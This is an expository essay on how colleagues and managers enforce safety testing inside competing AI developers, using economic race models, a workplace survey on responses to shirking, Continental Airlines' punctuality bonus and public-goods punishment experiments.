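# How colleagues and managers enforce safety work inside AI developers when rivals move faster

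## Why safety work inside a competing firm needs enforcement

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also do much of the checking on whether those models are safe. Their employees test a model before release, monitor it afterwards, investigate what goes wrong, and document all of this. The work takes time, and a competitor may release first in the meantime. Whether the work gets done therefore depends largely on what happens to an employee who skips it. Colleagues may object or say nothing, and a manager may cut the person's bonus or promote them for shipping early. Aviation and software companies faced the same problem long before AI developers did.

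### What the work is, and what skipping it looks like

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written from inside OpenAI, described responsible development as testing a system's safety and security while building it, evaluating its social impact before release, and being willing to delay the release or abandon the project if the results were bad. More recently, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) during training and deployment. They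 also agreed to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

Safety shirking means skipping, cutting back or rushing safety work that the developer's own rules or commitments require. An employee assigned to test several hundred ways of getting a model to help with a cyberattack before release might try a third of them and report the set as complete. Someone responsible for monitoring might close automated alarms without reading them. Someone investigating how a model got into a system it should never have touched might stop at the first plausible cause. Someone writing documentation might reuse last year's text with the new model's name on it.

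Shirking is hard for a manager to catch from test results alone, because thin and thorough testing often produce the same report, "no problems found." The following calculation uses the test from *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), an economic model of when firms release AI products. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an unsafe product with probability β. Suppose one product in five is unsafe. A clean result lowers the chance that a product is unsafe from 20 percent to about 2 percent if β = 0.9, but only to about 11 percent if β = 0.5.

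Discipline inside a firm can correct an engineer who skips a required test, but it can't stop the firm from lowering its own standard. If the firm deletes the requirement, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause scaling when safety measures lagged, an engineer who follows the new rule hasn't shirked, even if the outcome is much riskier. Discipline may even help the lower standard stick, since managers can enforce a lax rule as easily as a strict one. The two cases are harder to tell apart when a manager leaves the rule on paper but allows three days for a test that needs two weeks. The written standard then differs from the one used in practice, and an employee who insists on the written one may look like the person causing trouble.

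### A firm of 100 people

Suppose a firm has 100 employees with equal stakes in its success. An engineer who tests carefully gives up 10 units of benefit, in late evenings and lost credit for other work, while the firm gains 200, or 2 per employee. The net gain is 190, so the firm should want the testing done. But the engineer gives up 10 and gets back only 2, so shirking leaves the engineer 8 better off. This is the free-rider problem, in which each person bears the full burden of careful work but gets only a small share of its benefit. Every engineer has the same incentive to shirk, so the firm can end up with very little careful testing even if all its staff would prefer it.

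A sanction, meaning any cost that others impose on a person for their conduct, changes the sum. If the firm catches shirking half the time, a sanction of size S costs the shirker S/2 on average, so it must be at least 16 to cancel the gain of 8. More generally,

S ≥ (c − b/n) / p,

where c is the cost of care, b its total benefit, n the number of people who share the benefit, and p the chance of detection. Now let a rival's approaching release raise the cost of care to 20. The engineer gains 18 by shirking, and the sanction must be at least 36. The cost of care has doubled and the necessary sanction has more than doubled, because the engineer's share of the benefit is still only 2. Detection matters even more. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, which is not far-fetched when good and bad reports look alike, the two figures become 80 and 180. At some point the only penalty large enough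 is dismissal, and most managers would hesitate to dismiss someone over one thin test.

The engineer in this example cares only about the sum. Askell and colleagues treat companies in much the same way as a worst case, but say they do not find this plausible because the people who run and work in these companies care about what their products do. An engineer who would feel 8 units' worth of shame needs no sanction at the lower cost of care, but at the higher cost that shame falls 10 units short.

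When an engineer skips a safety test, colleagues without authority over the engineer can use peer sanctions, such as confrontation, criticism or exclusion. Managers can use managerial sanctions, which work through reviews, promotion, pay, assignments and dismissal. The internal checking team that the White House accord calls for can report the skipped test to the board committee, which can put pressure on executives. An outside assessor, meaning an independent organisation with access to the developer's models, staff or records, can report that the controls do not work. That finding applies to the firm, so somebody inside still has to pass the consequences on to whoever skipped the test. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method for outside checks, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted.

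Colleagues are the best placed of all these people to notice, because they know whether the test took an afternoon or a week. Suppose one of them does notice, and speaking up means a loss of 3 for that person, from an awkward conversation and perhaps a grudge. Suppose also that the intervention has a 36 percent chance of success, close to the one-in-three rate that employees report in surveys. Success gives the colleague the same 2 as everybody else, so the expected gain is only 0.72 against a loss of 3, and the colleague stays silent. This is a terrible outcome for the firm, because the intervention would have produced an average gain of 68 (36 percent of 190) for that loss of 3.

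Economists call it second-order free-riding when people leave the burden of confronting or reporting a shirker to others. Requiring everyone to report shirkers does not solve the problem, because someone then has to confront the people who fail to report.

The missing 2.28 could come from esteem, if colleagues think better of a person who speaks up, from a sense of duty, or from pay. Group incentive pay, which depends on the results of a team or firm, would be enough with equal shares only in firms far smaller than the large AI developers. The colleague breaks even when a successful intervention is worth 8.33 to them personally, and with equal shares that happens only in a firm of 24 people or fewer. The engineer's own temptation disappears only at 20 people or fewer, or at 10 or fewer once rivalry has made care more burdensome.

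The figure of 3 may also be too low. If the engineer's manager is delighted with the early release, the colleague risks retaliation for raising the concern, and the true figure could be several times higher. The example also assumes that everyone agrees who the 100 are. A contractor who spots the shortcut may have no share in the 200, and the engineer may not accept that a contractor has the right to object.

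### How a rival raises the cost of care

The jump from 10 to 20 was an assumption. Several economic models from 2026 give reasons to expect something like it, although they represent decisions by whole firms, not by individual engineers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of the very valuable outcome of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, and the industry reaches AGI sooner and with a greater risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep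 racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. With few competitors, it can make the outcome safer, because firms spend part of the money on safety. Above the same critical number, it makes the outcome more dangerous. A bigger budget for a developer therefore doesn't guarantee better-funded testing.

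Choi and colleagues study the decision to release, which is closer to what a testing team experiences. In their model, two firms each have a product that may be unsafe, and each can release it immediately or delay release to test it. Because the products use similar technology, if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. If only one firm releases immediately and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other firm enters. A firm whose product proves unsafe pays damages, but these may cover only part of the harm to society.

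A numerical example shows how competition creates pressure to release products untested. Suppose each of two firms has a product that is unsafe with probability 20 percent, and that a safe product earns 1 per period while an unsafe one costs its maker 5. Immediate release then loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.8 earned, 1.0 paid out). If testing is perfect, the two firms together do best by waiting, since they would learn nothing more from a release. But a firm that goes first gains market share whenever both products prove safe, which happens 72 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.5. If the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market instead of half, the head start is worth 0.72 × 0.3, or about 0.22, when the two periods count equally. This exceeds the loss of 0.2, so each firm releases without testing, whatever it expects the other to do.

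If the first mover's share falls to 75 percent, the head start is worth 0.18, and each firm will do what it expects its rival to do. A firm that expects a release will also release because two firms in the market split the first-period loss, so each bears only 0.1. Both waiting and both releasing are stable outcomes, but both firms are better off if they wait. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both release a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Once the first mover's share drops below about 64 percent, each firm waits whatever it expects its rival to do.

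Competition can also delay releases. When testing is poor and two firms' products are very similar, each firm would prefer that the other release first and reveal whether the technology is safe, so both may wait longer than is best for them jointly. Being first may also bring little benefit. Askell and colleagues pointed to research in which late entrants often do better, and said their argument covers only cases with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Without that advantage, engineers have little reason to hurry because of a rival.

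Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. The engineer faces the same problem, with a hundredth instead of a third. Under a rule that bound all three labs, one more month of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced cumulative hazard by 0.0025, on a scale where a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is about 1.39. A racing lab would accept the month only if it reduced hazard by 0.083, 33 times as much, and the contest for the prize accounts for nine tenths of the 0.083. The direction of the result deserves more confidence than the factor of 33, which depends on assumed inputs rather than measurements. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and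 set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research.

We can reasonably infer how this affects the engineer. When a month is worth more to the firm, its managers set tighter deadlines and give more credit for meeting them, which makes two extra weeks of testing harder to ask for. In the example of the 100 employees, this raises the cost from 10 to 20, and the firm still wants the test. If rivalry pushed the cost above 200, the firm would be better off dropping the requirement, and there would be no shirking to punish.

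*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence on how people respond to competition. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. People playing a game are in a very different situation from engineers with a release date, but if the pattern carries over, the pressure on safety work should be worst at whichever developer is trailing.

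### When one firm's caution slows its rivals

In the Chicago study, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can benefit, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. So careful testing need not give a less careful company the lead, which is an objection that employees who want such testing often hear.

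Gan's result is less encouraging. If N labs start out level, the prize for winning the race is Π, and each lab is worth B without the prize, then a small act of restraint by one lab makes the others slow down when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up when it is smaller. With two labs, N(N − 2) is zero, so the rival always slows down. For the others to slow down, the prize must be worth more than three times B with three labs, eight times B with four, and twenty-four times B with six.

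When one lab slows, each rival becomes more likely to win. It then has more to lose from a catastrophe, which favours caution. But with three or more labs in the race, its better odds also increase the effect of each additional month of lead, which favours speed. The first effect is stronger only when the prize is large enough. Gan's baseline, with three labs and a prize of exactly three times B, is at the threshold, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint. A large one makes them slow down, but only partway, and achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

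Rivals also have to be able to see the restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can permanently stop development. When the risk is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop provided the other does. If stopping is immediately visible, one firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and follow. Racing until disaster strikes can become self-sustaining if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop. Faster detection does not always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first.

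*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models firms that can pause and resume. It compares racing flat out with restraint, which means holding capabilities near the level that safety research can support. Only racing is stable at low levels of danger, both are stable at intermediate levels, and only restraint is stable at high levels. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

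Safety shirking makes restraint hard to see in this way, because a testing policy that engineers quietly skip looks the same from outside as one they follow. A developer that cannot enforce its rules on its own staff therefore has little to show a sceptical competitor. Audits of the kind in the White House accord could help with that, but they do not reduce the incentive to hurry, because the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan tested the effect of making every lab raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 percent, and would have fallen further if the labs had not responded by also putting more into research. The signatories are responsible for enforcing the accord. Trump called it morally binding and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

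## Who confronts a shirking colleague: fourteen companies and Continental Airlines

In the example of the 100 employees, a colleague notices a thin test and says nothing, because speaking up would lose them 3 and gain them less than 1 on average. Real employees speak up much more often than this predicts. The best evidence on when they do comes from ordinary, mostly American workplaces and concerns people who work slowly or badly, not those who skip safety tests.

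*Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* (Freeman, Kruse and Blasi, 2010) draws on two samples. The first is about 2,200 answers to questions the researchers placed in the 2002 and 2006 rounds of the General Social Survey, which covers a representative sample of American adults. The second is a survey of more than 40,000 employees at some 320 sites of 14 companies, all of which had some form of group incentive pay, such as profit sharing, company stock or stock options. The companies were not randomly selected, and many others refused to take part. At the 14, an average of 53 percent of staff responded.

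Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how easily they could see whether their co-workers were working well or poorly. In the national sample 77 percent chose 7 or higher, and in the 14 companies 62 percent did. Freeman and colleagues then asked what respondents would do about a fellow employee who was "not working as hard or well as he or she should". Respondents rated how likely they were to talk to the person, tell a supervisor, or do nothing, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 4 ("very likely"). Some questionnaires added a fourth option, raising it in a work group.

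The anti-shirking index is the sum of the three answers, with "do nothing" reverse-scored. It runs from 3, for someone who would almost certainly let the matter go, to 12, for someone very likely both to confront the colleague and to report them. A person who would talk to the colleague privately but never go to a manager scores 9. The national average was 7.8, and scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.9.

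### What employees did, and how it went

People may overstate their courage in a questionnaire, so Freeman and colleagues also asked staff at some of the companies about past cases. Of these respondents, 59 percent had seen a colleague work poorly over an extended period. Of those who had, 34 percent talked to the person, 46 percent told a supervisor or manager, 20 percent raised it in a work group or team, and 29 percent did nothing (they could give more than one answer). Among those who called themselves very likely to talk to a shirker, 82 percent had done so, compared with 6 percent of those who called themselves not at all likely. Respondents answered both questions in one sitting and may have wanted to appear consistent, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

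More people went to a manager about a shirking colleague than spoke to the colleague, so managerial sanctions often start with a peer's report. Grieder and Schuhmacher (2025) note in *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* that colleagues usually know more about each other's actions than their superiors do. A manager who wants to penalise inadequate testing will often depend on someone in the team to mention it.

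When Freeman and colleagues offered a list of possible reasons for keeping quiet about a shirking colleague, 45 percent of respondents chose "it's the supervisor's job, not mine", 41 percent thought the shirker would resent it, and 23 percent feared that other employees would react poorly. Only 8 percent said that some other employee would probably act, which is second-order free-riding, and another 8 percent pointed to the lack of any financial benefit. These small figures probably understate the problem, because few people like to admit that they leave an unpleasant task to others, and calling it the supervisor's job is a respectable way to do that. An AI developer that sets up a separate checking team, as the White House accord calls for, may give its engineers a similar excuse.

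Of those who did act, 36 percent said the shirker's performance improved, 39 percent said it did not, and the rest didn't know. Thirty-five percent said the shirker resented the intervention, but 45 percent said other employees appreciated it, and 40 percent said the supervisor did.

The success rate is 48 percent if the people who didn't know are left out. That would raise the expected gain in the 100-person example from 0.72 to 0.96, still far below the 3 that a person loses by speaking up. Thanks from colleagues and supervisors seem more likely to close the gap. But an engineer can count on them only if the rest of the team thinks the skipped work mattered.

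### What makes people more willing to act

Freeman and colleagues estimated how the index varies with features of the workplace and the job, holding constant such things as occupation, age, pay and length of service. The main estimates look like this when put on a common footing:

| Condition | Difference in the index (3 to 12) | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace of 1–9 people, compared with 1,000 or more | +1.0 to +1.3 | National |
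| Workplace of 100–999 people, compared with 1,000 or more | +0.4 | National |
| Co-workers' performance very easy to see, compared with not at all | +1.3 | 14 companies |
| A frequent say in how the job is done | +1.2 | National |
| Work in a team | +0.8 | National |
| Highest trust in management, compared with lowest | +0.8 | 14 companies |
| High job security | +0.4 | 14 companies |
| Five more points on the group-pay scale | +0.4 to +0.6 | National |
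| Five more points on the group-pay scale | +0.1 | 14 companies |

Employees score points on the group-pay scale for each scheme that covers them and for the amount of money involved, and a score of 5 or more counts as high. Group pay is the main subject of the study, and its effect is statistically reliable, but it is one of the smaller influences in the table. In the 14 companies, having a secure job is associated with about as large a difference as 16 points of group pay. This may be partly because the company estimates compare people within the same firm, where most employees already have some group pay. Even so, a firm that wanted its staff to challenge each other would do better to start by making their work visible and giving them a say in it.

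Group pay also had less effect in larger workplaces, as expected from the free-rider problem. In national workplaces with fewer than ten people, each point of group pay raised the index by 0.28. In workplaces with 100 people or more, the increase was between 0.03 and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

The form of the pay matters too. Gain sharing, which ties a payment to the results of a particular unit or department, raised the index in the company sample, and larger payments raised it further. Eligibility for profit sharing alone lowered the index by 0.18, while larger payments raised it, so people with a small profit share were less willing to act than people with none. The estimates imply that the two effects cancel at a payment of roughly 30 percent of base pay, although that figure is imprecise. Freeman and colleagues suggest that a shirker is more likely to resent a colleague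 who seems to be acting for money, and that a small payment doesn't make up for this resentment.

Individual bonuses show the reverse pattern. Eligibility raised the index by 0.25, but larger bonuses lowered it, and the advantage disappeared once the bonus reached about half of base pay. Large individual rewards may keep people focused on their own work and make colleagues competitors. INSEAD Knowledge's *How your bonus affects your colleagues behaviour* describes a related case in which a company moved salespeople from individual performance pay to fixed salaries. Their average monthly pay fell by about 16 percent, yet they worked harder at their own tasks and collaborated more, and the improvement grew with the number of teammates who had switched. Collaborating is easier than confronting someone, but an engineer whose bonus depends on personal output has little reason to do either.

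Equity, the form of group pay that matters most at AI developers, was only weakly linked to willingness to act in the survey. Employees who had received a stock option grant in the past year were somewhat more willing to act (0.21 on the index), but the size of the grant made no detectable difference. Once Freeman and colleagues controlled for other kinds of pay and working conditions, owning company stock made no detectable difference either. They think ownership works largely by making people feel like owners, and that it needs a suitable company culture.

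Trust in management is one part of that culture. In the national sample, group pay had its clearest effect among people who strongly agreed that management was trustworthy, plausibly because people expect to see some of the money only if they trust the managers who will divide it. But in the company sample, group pay also had a positive effect among the employees with the least trust in management, and Freeman and colleagues have no ready explanation for this.

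Close supervision weakens the effect of group pay. People under close supervision scored slightly lower to begin with, and each extra point on the supervision scale also removed about half of the average effect of group pay. Freeman and colleagues suspect that employees resent the mixed message of being offered a share of the results and then watched closely anyway. A developer that responds to thin testing by checking everyone's work may therefore lose some of the help it was getting from colleagues, though it may still benefit overall if the checks catch enough problems.

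Group pay also had less effect on people who planned to look for another job within a year, presumably because they did not expect to be there when the money arrived. Its effect was weaker in companies with high injury rates, too. This is the survey's closest finding to safety, and it is discouraging, although Freeman and colleagues suggest only that injuries may damage relations with management or shorten the time people expect to stay.

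### One firm before and after profit sharing

Comparisons between employees can't rule out that firms with cooperative staff are more inclined to share profits. One of the companies was about to introduce a new profit-sharing plan, so Freeman and colleagues surveyed its staff beforehand and again six months later, when the plan was in place. They received 273 responses the first time and 428 the second.

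The share of employees who said they were eligible for profit sharing rose from 59 to 88 percent. The share who were somewhat or very likely to talk to a shirking colleague rose from 42 to 55 percent, and the share who gave lost bonus or stock value as a reason for acting rose from 39 to 56 percent. No other answers in the questionnaire changed significantly, which makes it less likely that a general improvement in mood or a different mix of respondents explains these increases.

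The plan seems only to have made people who would have done something anyway more willing to approach the colleague directly. The share likely to do nothing stayed at 34 percent, and the share likely to tell a manager rose only from 64 to 68 percent, which could be chance. The study had no comparison firm, and six months is too short to show whether the effect lasted.

Freeman and colleagues also had no direct measure of shirking across the survey, so they relied on employees' ratings of their co-workers' effort. People who were very likely to talk to a shirker rated that effort at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.7 among people who were not at all likely to. Worksites with a higher average index also had higher ratings. The causation could easily run the other way, since objecting to one slacker takes less courage where everybody else works hard.

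For AI developers, the larger problem is that working hard is different from working safely. A slow colleague makes more work for everyone else, and the most common reason for acting, chosen by 56 percent of respondents, was that poor performance could affect their own job. An engineer who skips a safety test saves colleagues work, at least until something goes wrong, and may also be one of the hardest-working people on the team.

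### Continental's $65 bonus

Continental Airlines provides evidence from actual performance. In 1994 it had the worst average punctuality ranking of the ten airlines that reported to the US Department of Transportation, which counted a flight as late if it arrived 15 minutes or more behind schedule. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2011) describes how, in February 1995, Continental began paying each full-time employee $65 for every month in which it ranked among the top five. From 1996 it paid $65 for second or third place and $100 for first. By 2000 it also paid $65 in any month when at least 80 percent of its flights were on time, according to Breaking Travel News' *Continental airlines ranked No. 1 for on-time performance in 2000*. The bonus therefore no longer depended entirely on how rivals did.

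By the reasoning of the 100-person example, Continental's bonus scheme should have failed. *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (Knez and Simester, 2001) reports that the scheme covered 35,000 hourly employees. If one baggage handler's extra effort raised the chance of a top-five month by one in a thousand, which is a generous assumption, the staff as a whole would gain about $2,275 on average, of which the handler would receive six and a half cents.

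Yet Continental's staff earned the bonus in 10 of the first 12 months. Not all of this success can be credited to the bonus, because at the same time Continental gave aircraft more time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport. Knez and Simester addressed part of this problem in the working-paper version, *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (2000). They compared the change in performance at airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with the change at airports where Continental's flights were handled by outside contractors, whose workers were not eligible. They concluded that the scheme raised performance.

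The comparison is good evidence against the new timetable as the explanation, because the timetable affected flights at both sets of airports. It is weaker evidence against the new managers as the explanation, because they had more control over Continental's own staff than over a contractor's. It could also understate the effect of the bonus, because aircraft fly between the two sets of airports and a prompt departure from one helps the next stay on schedule.

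Contractors may perform differently even without a bonus. In *What Does Governance Do?*, Forbes, Gil and Zanarone (2025) found that flights run by a major US airline's own employees were delayed about seven minutes less on average than similar flights run by outside regional airlines. However, regional airlines with a valuable long-term relationship with the major airline did about as well as its own staff. A constant difference like this would not distort Knez and Simester's result, because they compared changes in performance rather than levels.

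To explain why the scheme worked, Knez and Simester point to Continental's autonomous work groups, whose members could monitor each other. The people who get an aircraft ready for departure can see who is holding it up. Working in a small group doesn't change the six and a half cents, but it makes slacking easier to notice and gives the slacker reason to care what a few particular colleagues think. This fits the survey, in which visible work and teamwork were both associated with a higher index. The explanation remains an inference from how the work was organised. The comparison between airports shows that the bonus worked, but not that colleagues confronted each other.

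The bonus could also have worked without any confrontation. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, point out that in Knez and Simester's account, a late flight ties up gates, staff and equipment that other flights need. One group's effort is largely wasted if the next group is slow. A company-wide bonus may have assured each group that the others would try harder too.

Brandts and Cooper tested this idea in the laboratory. Four participants played the employees of a firm whose output depended on whichever of them made the least effort. While the bonus rate was low, the groups usually sank to the lowest level of effort. Raising the rate got them working harder, but a large increase achieved no more than a small one, and effort held up when the experimenters later reduced the rate. Brandts and Cooper concluded that the increase mattered mainly as a signal for everyone to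 change at the same time. That would help to explain how $65 could get employees across an airline to work harder. It might also be why a new profit-sharing plan produced such a visible change at the firm in the survey, even though group pay explains so little of the difference between employees.

If this is right, a modest bonus for the whole staff could improve safety testing wherever engineers would test carefully if they were sure others would too. It would do little in the 100-person example, because an engineer there is 8 better off shirking no matter what everyone else does, and a signal doesn't change that.

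### Hitting the 15-minute mark

Continental's staff also learned to target the measure. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe used each flight's touchdown time to predict how late it would reach its gate. During the first three years of the scheme, Continental flights predicted to be 15 to 16 minutes late spent about 13 percent less time taxiing to the gate than flights predicted to be less than 10 minutes late, a saving of about 47 seconds. Staff hurried flights that were already very late less, although those passengers had the most to complain about. Flights in the 15-to-16-minute range were also 11 percentage points more likely to arrive exactly one minute earlier than predicted, compared with a normal rate of about 20 percent.

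Some of this came from flights actually arriving sooner, and some probably came from false reporting. Most of Continental's aircraft recorded their arrival times automatically, but Forbes and colleagues judged that about 19 percent had times entered by hand. The pattern appeared in both groups and was stronger in the second. They found no sign of it at airlines without a bonus, although the official ranking gave those airlines the same reason to cut a minute from the same flights.

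One September, Continental came second to Southwest. According to Aviation Week's *Continental has paid*, Continental could have come first if eight flights a day had arrived one minute earlier and two more had arrived two minutes earlier. At least in a close month, a gate crew that saved a minute on one flight could reasonably believe its effort mattered.

Later schemes set targets that were out of reach. American Airlines, US Airways and United introduced similar bonuses between 2003 and 2009, but US Airways paid only for first place, and American and United only for first or second. By then the ranking covered 17 to 20 airlines, and Hawaiian Airlines regularly did far better than the large carriers. Staff at American and US Airways earned nothing in the first year, and Forbes and colleagues found no sign that employees at any of the three airlines treated flights near the 15-minute mark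 differently.

An AI developer that paid everyone a bonus for completing all safety tests by the launch date would risk a similar result. Colleagues would have a reason to chase missing tests, but also to accept superficial ones, since those would be recorded as complete too. The outcome would be worse than at Continental, where minutes saved at the threshold, when they were real, at least saved somebody time.

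Continental also had to decide who would share the bonus. In *Working Together*, a chapter of his book *From Worst to First*, its chief executive Gordon Bethune recalls that an employee in Newark understood why pilots, gate agents and baggage handlers received it, but asked why people who took reservations by telephone did too. Bethune compared employees to the parts of a watch and thought the airline needed all of them. Continental paid the bonus to people with almost no influence over a departure and left out contractors who handled its aircraft. That suited a bonus based on the whole airline's results, but at airports where contractors did this work, the people best placed to object to a slow crew had no share in it.

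### What a large AI developer has, and what it lacks

Some of the conditions that favour peer enforcement are probably present at a large AI developer. Engineers work in teams, can see much of each other's work, and tend to have more say over how they do their jobs than most employees in the survey. Their high fixed pay also helps, because group pay had a stronger effect in the 14 companies among people who thought their fixed pay was at or above the market rate.

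The developer is not a small workplace, but it can partly make up for that by organising testing in small teams with a clear shared responsibility, as Continental did with its ground crews. Job security and trust in management vary between developers and can change quickly. Staff who expect to move to a competitor within a year have less reason to protect the firm's results. Equity complicates this, because people who leave may keep their shares and still gain if the company does well, but they can no longer see how long their former colleagues spend on a test.

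Equity awards at AI developers can also be much larger than those common at the 14 companies. An employee with $10 million of stock in a developer worth $500 billion owns one fifty-thousandth of the company. If skipping a test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a failure that destroys $50 billion of the company's value, doing the test is worth $50 million to the company and $1,000 to the employee. If confronting the shirker works 36 percent of the time, the employee gains $360 on average from speaking up. That may be enough to make up for an awkward conversation, but it is hardly enough to make up for damage to the employee's career.

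The same shareholding can make the employee oppose the test. Suppose the test would delay the release by two weeks, and a rival's head start would cost the company 0.1 percent of its value. The company would lose $500 million by waiting, and the employee would lose $10,000. Both would then be better off skipping the test, even if the company had publicly promised to run it, and an engineer who insisted on it would be costing colleagues money. Neither calculation includes harm to people outside the company.

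Continental's staff faced less of this conflict because their bonus depended on beating rival airlines at punctuality, which was also what colleagues were supposed to demand of each other. Employees who hold shares in an AI developer gain from whatever investors value, which in a close race may well be an early release.

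## Experiments on punishment within groups that compete

In laboratory experiments, unlike in surveys, researchers can charge participants to punish someone and count how many pay. Most of these experiments use the public-goods game, in which each group member decides how much of their own money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone equally, so members can free-ride on what others contribute.

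### What people will pay to punish a free rider

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play the game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. If all four contributed everything, each finished with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each kept 20. A player who kept everything while the other three contributed everything finished with 44, and the others with 24.

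The same students also played a version with punishment. After each round, they saw what every member had contributed and could pay to reduce others' earnings. Each punishment point removed 10 percent of the recipient's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token and two cost 2, but the price then rose faster, up to 30 tokens for ten points.

At these prices, punishment costs the group little, but a selfish individual still has no reason to pay for it. If each of the three contributors assigns one point to the free rider with 44 tokens, the free rider drops to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Each contributor spends 1 token on this and doesn't get it back, so a player who cared only about money would leave the punishing to the other two. If everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes, and contributions should be the same as in the game without punishment.

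They were very different, as the average contributions out of 20 tokens show:

| Groups and rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round, average of ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, average of ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of players in the stable groups contributed everything they had, whereas 53 percent of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and fell as soon as they removed it, so the threat of punishment alone caused much of the increase.

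In stable groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to cut earnings of 44 tokens to about 14. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger. Free riding provoked strong negative emotions in contributors, which were stronger the further the free rider fell short. Anger would also explain why people punished strangers they were very unlikely to meet again.

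These players solved the problem that kept the colleague silent in the firm of 100 people, but they had several advantages. They were in a group of only four and could see exactly what each person had contributed. They were also anonymous, and a punished player learned only the total points received, not who had assigned them. By contrast, an engineer who confronts a colleague over a weak safety test has to keep working with that colleague.

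Punishment also uses up money. Each token contributed makes the group 0.6 tokens richer, so the rise in contributions from 7.5 to 17.0 in the stable groups was worth 5.7 tokens per person per round. If the punishers' fees and the losses of the punished add up to more than that, the group would have earned more without punishment. According to *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, another public-goods experiment, average earnings usually fall in games that allow punishment.

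### Punishing the people who contribute most

Some players in Zurich also punished people who had contributed more than average, though much less heavily than low contributors, and the punishment did not depend much on how far above average they were. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 16 groups of students around the world and found that punishment of high contributors was far more common in some places than in others. In some cities, including Boston and Copenhagen, players punished almost only low contributors. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they punished high contributors about as much as low ones. In some places, punishing high contributors cancelled the rise in contributions that punishment otherwise brings. It was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion.

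Revenge is one likely motive for punishing high contributors, since a free rider who has just lost most of a round's earnings to punishment can guess that a high contributor was responsible. High contributors also make everybody else look bad. If one engineer on a testing team spends two weeks on a test that others finish in an afternoon, a manager may ask what the others left out.

The engineer's position is worse than that of a high contributor in the game. A high contributor makes every other member richer, so people who punish one are acting against their own interest. An engineer who tests slowly may hold up a release that colleagues are counting on, which gives those colleagues a selfish reason to object.

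### What rivalry between groups does

Rivalry between groups makes people contribute more, even without punishment. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, it sharply raised contributions even though the experimenters formed new groups every round, and it also raised average earnings. It did so by bringing individual and group interests closer together, since a player who held back risked losing to the other group. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) removed the lowest-earning groups from the game, and contributions became very high.

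In *The origins of human prosociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) looked for the same effect in real workplaces as well as in the laboratory. They measured trust with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted. They report in their preprint that among 614 American workers, trust was higher in industries where the 50 largest firms had a smaller share of sales. Where that share was ten percentage points lower, the proportion of workers who trusted others was about two percentage points higher.

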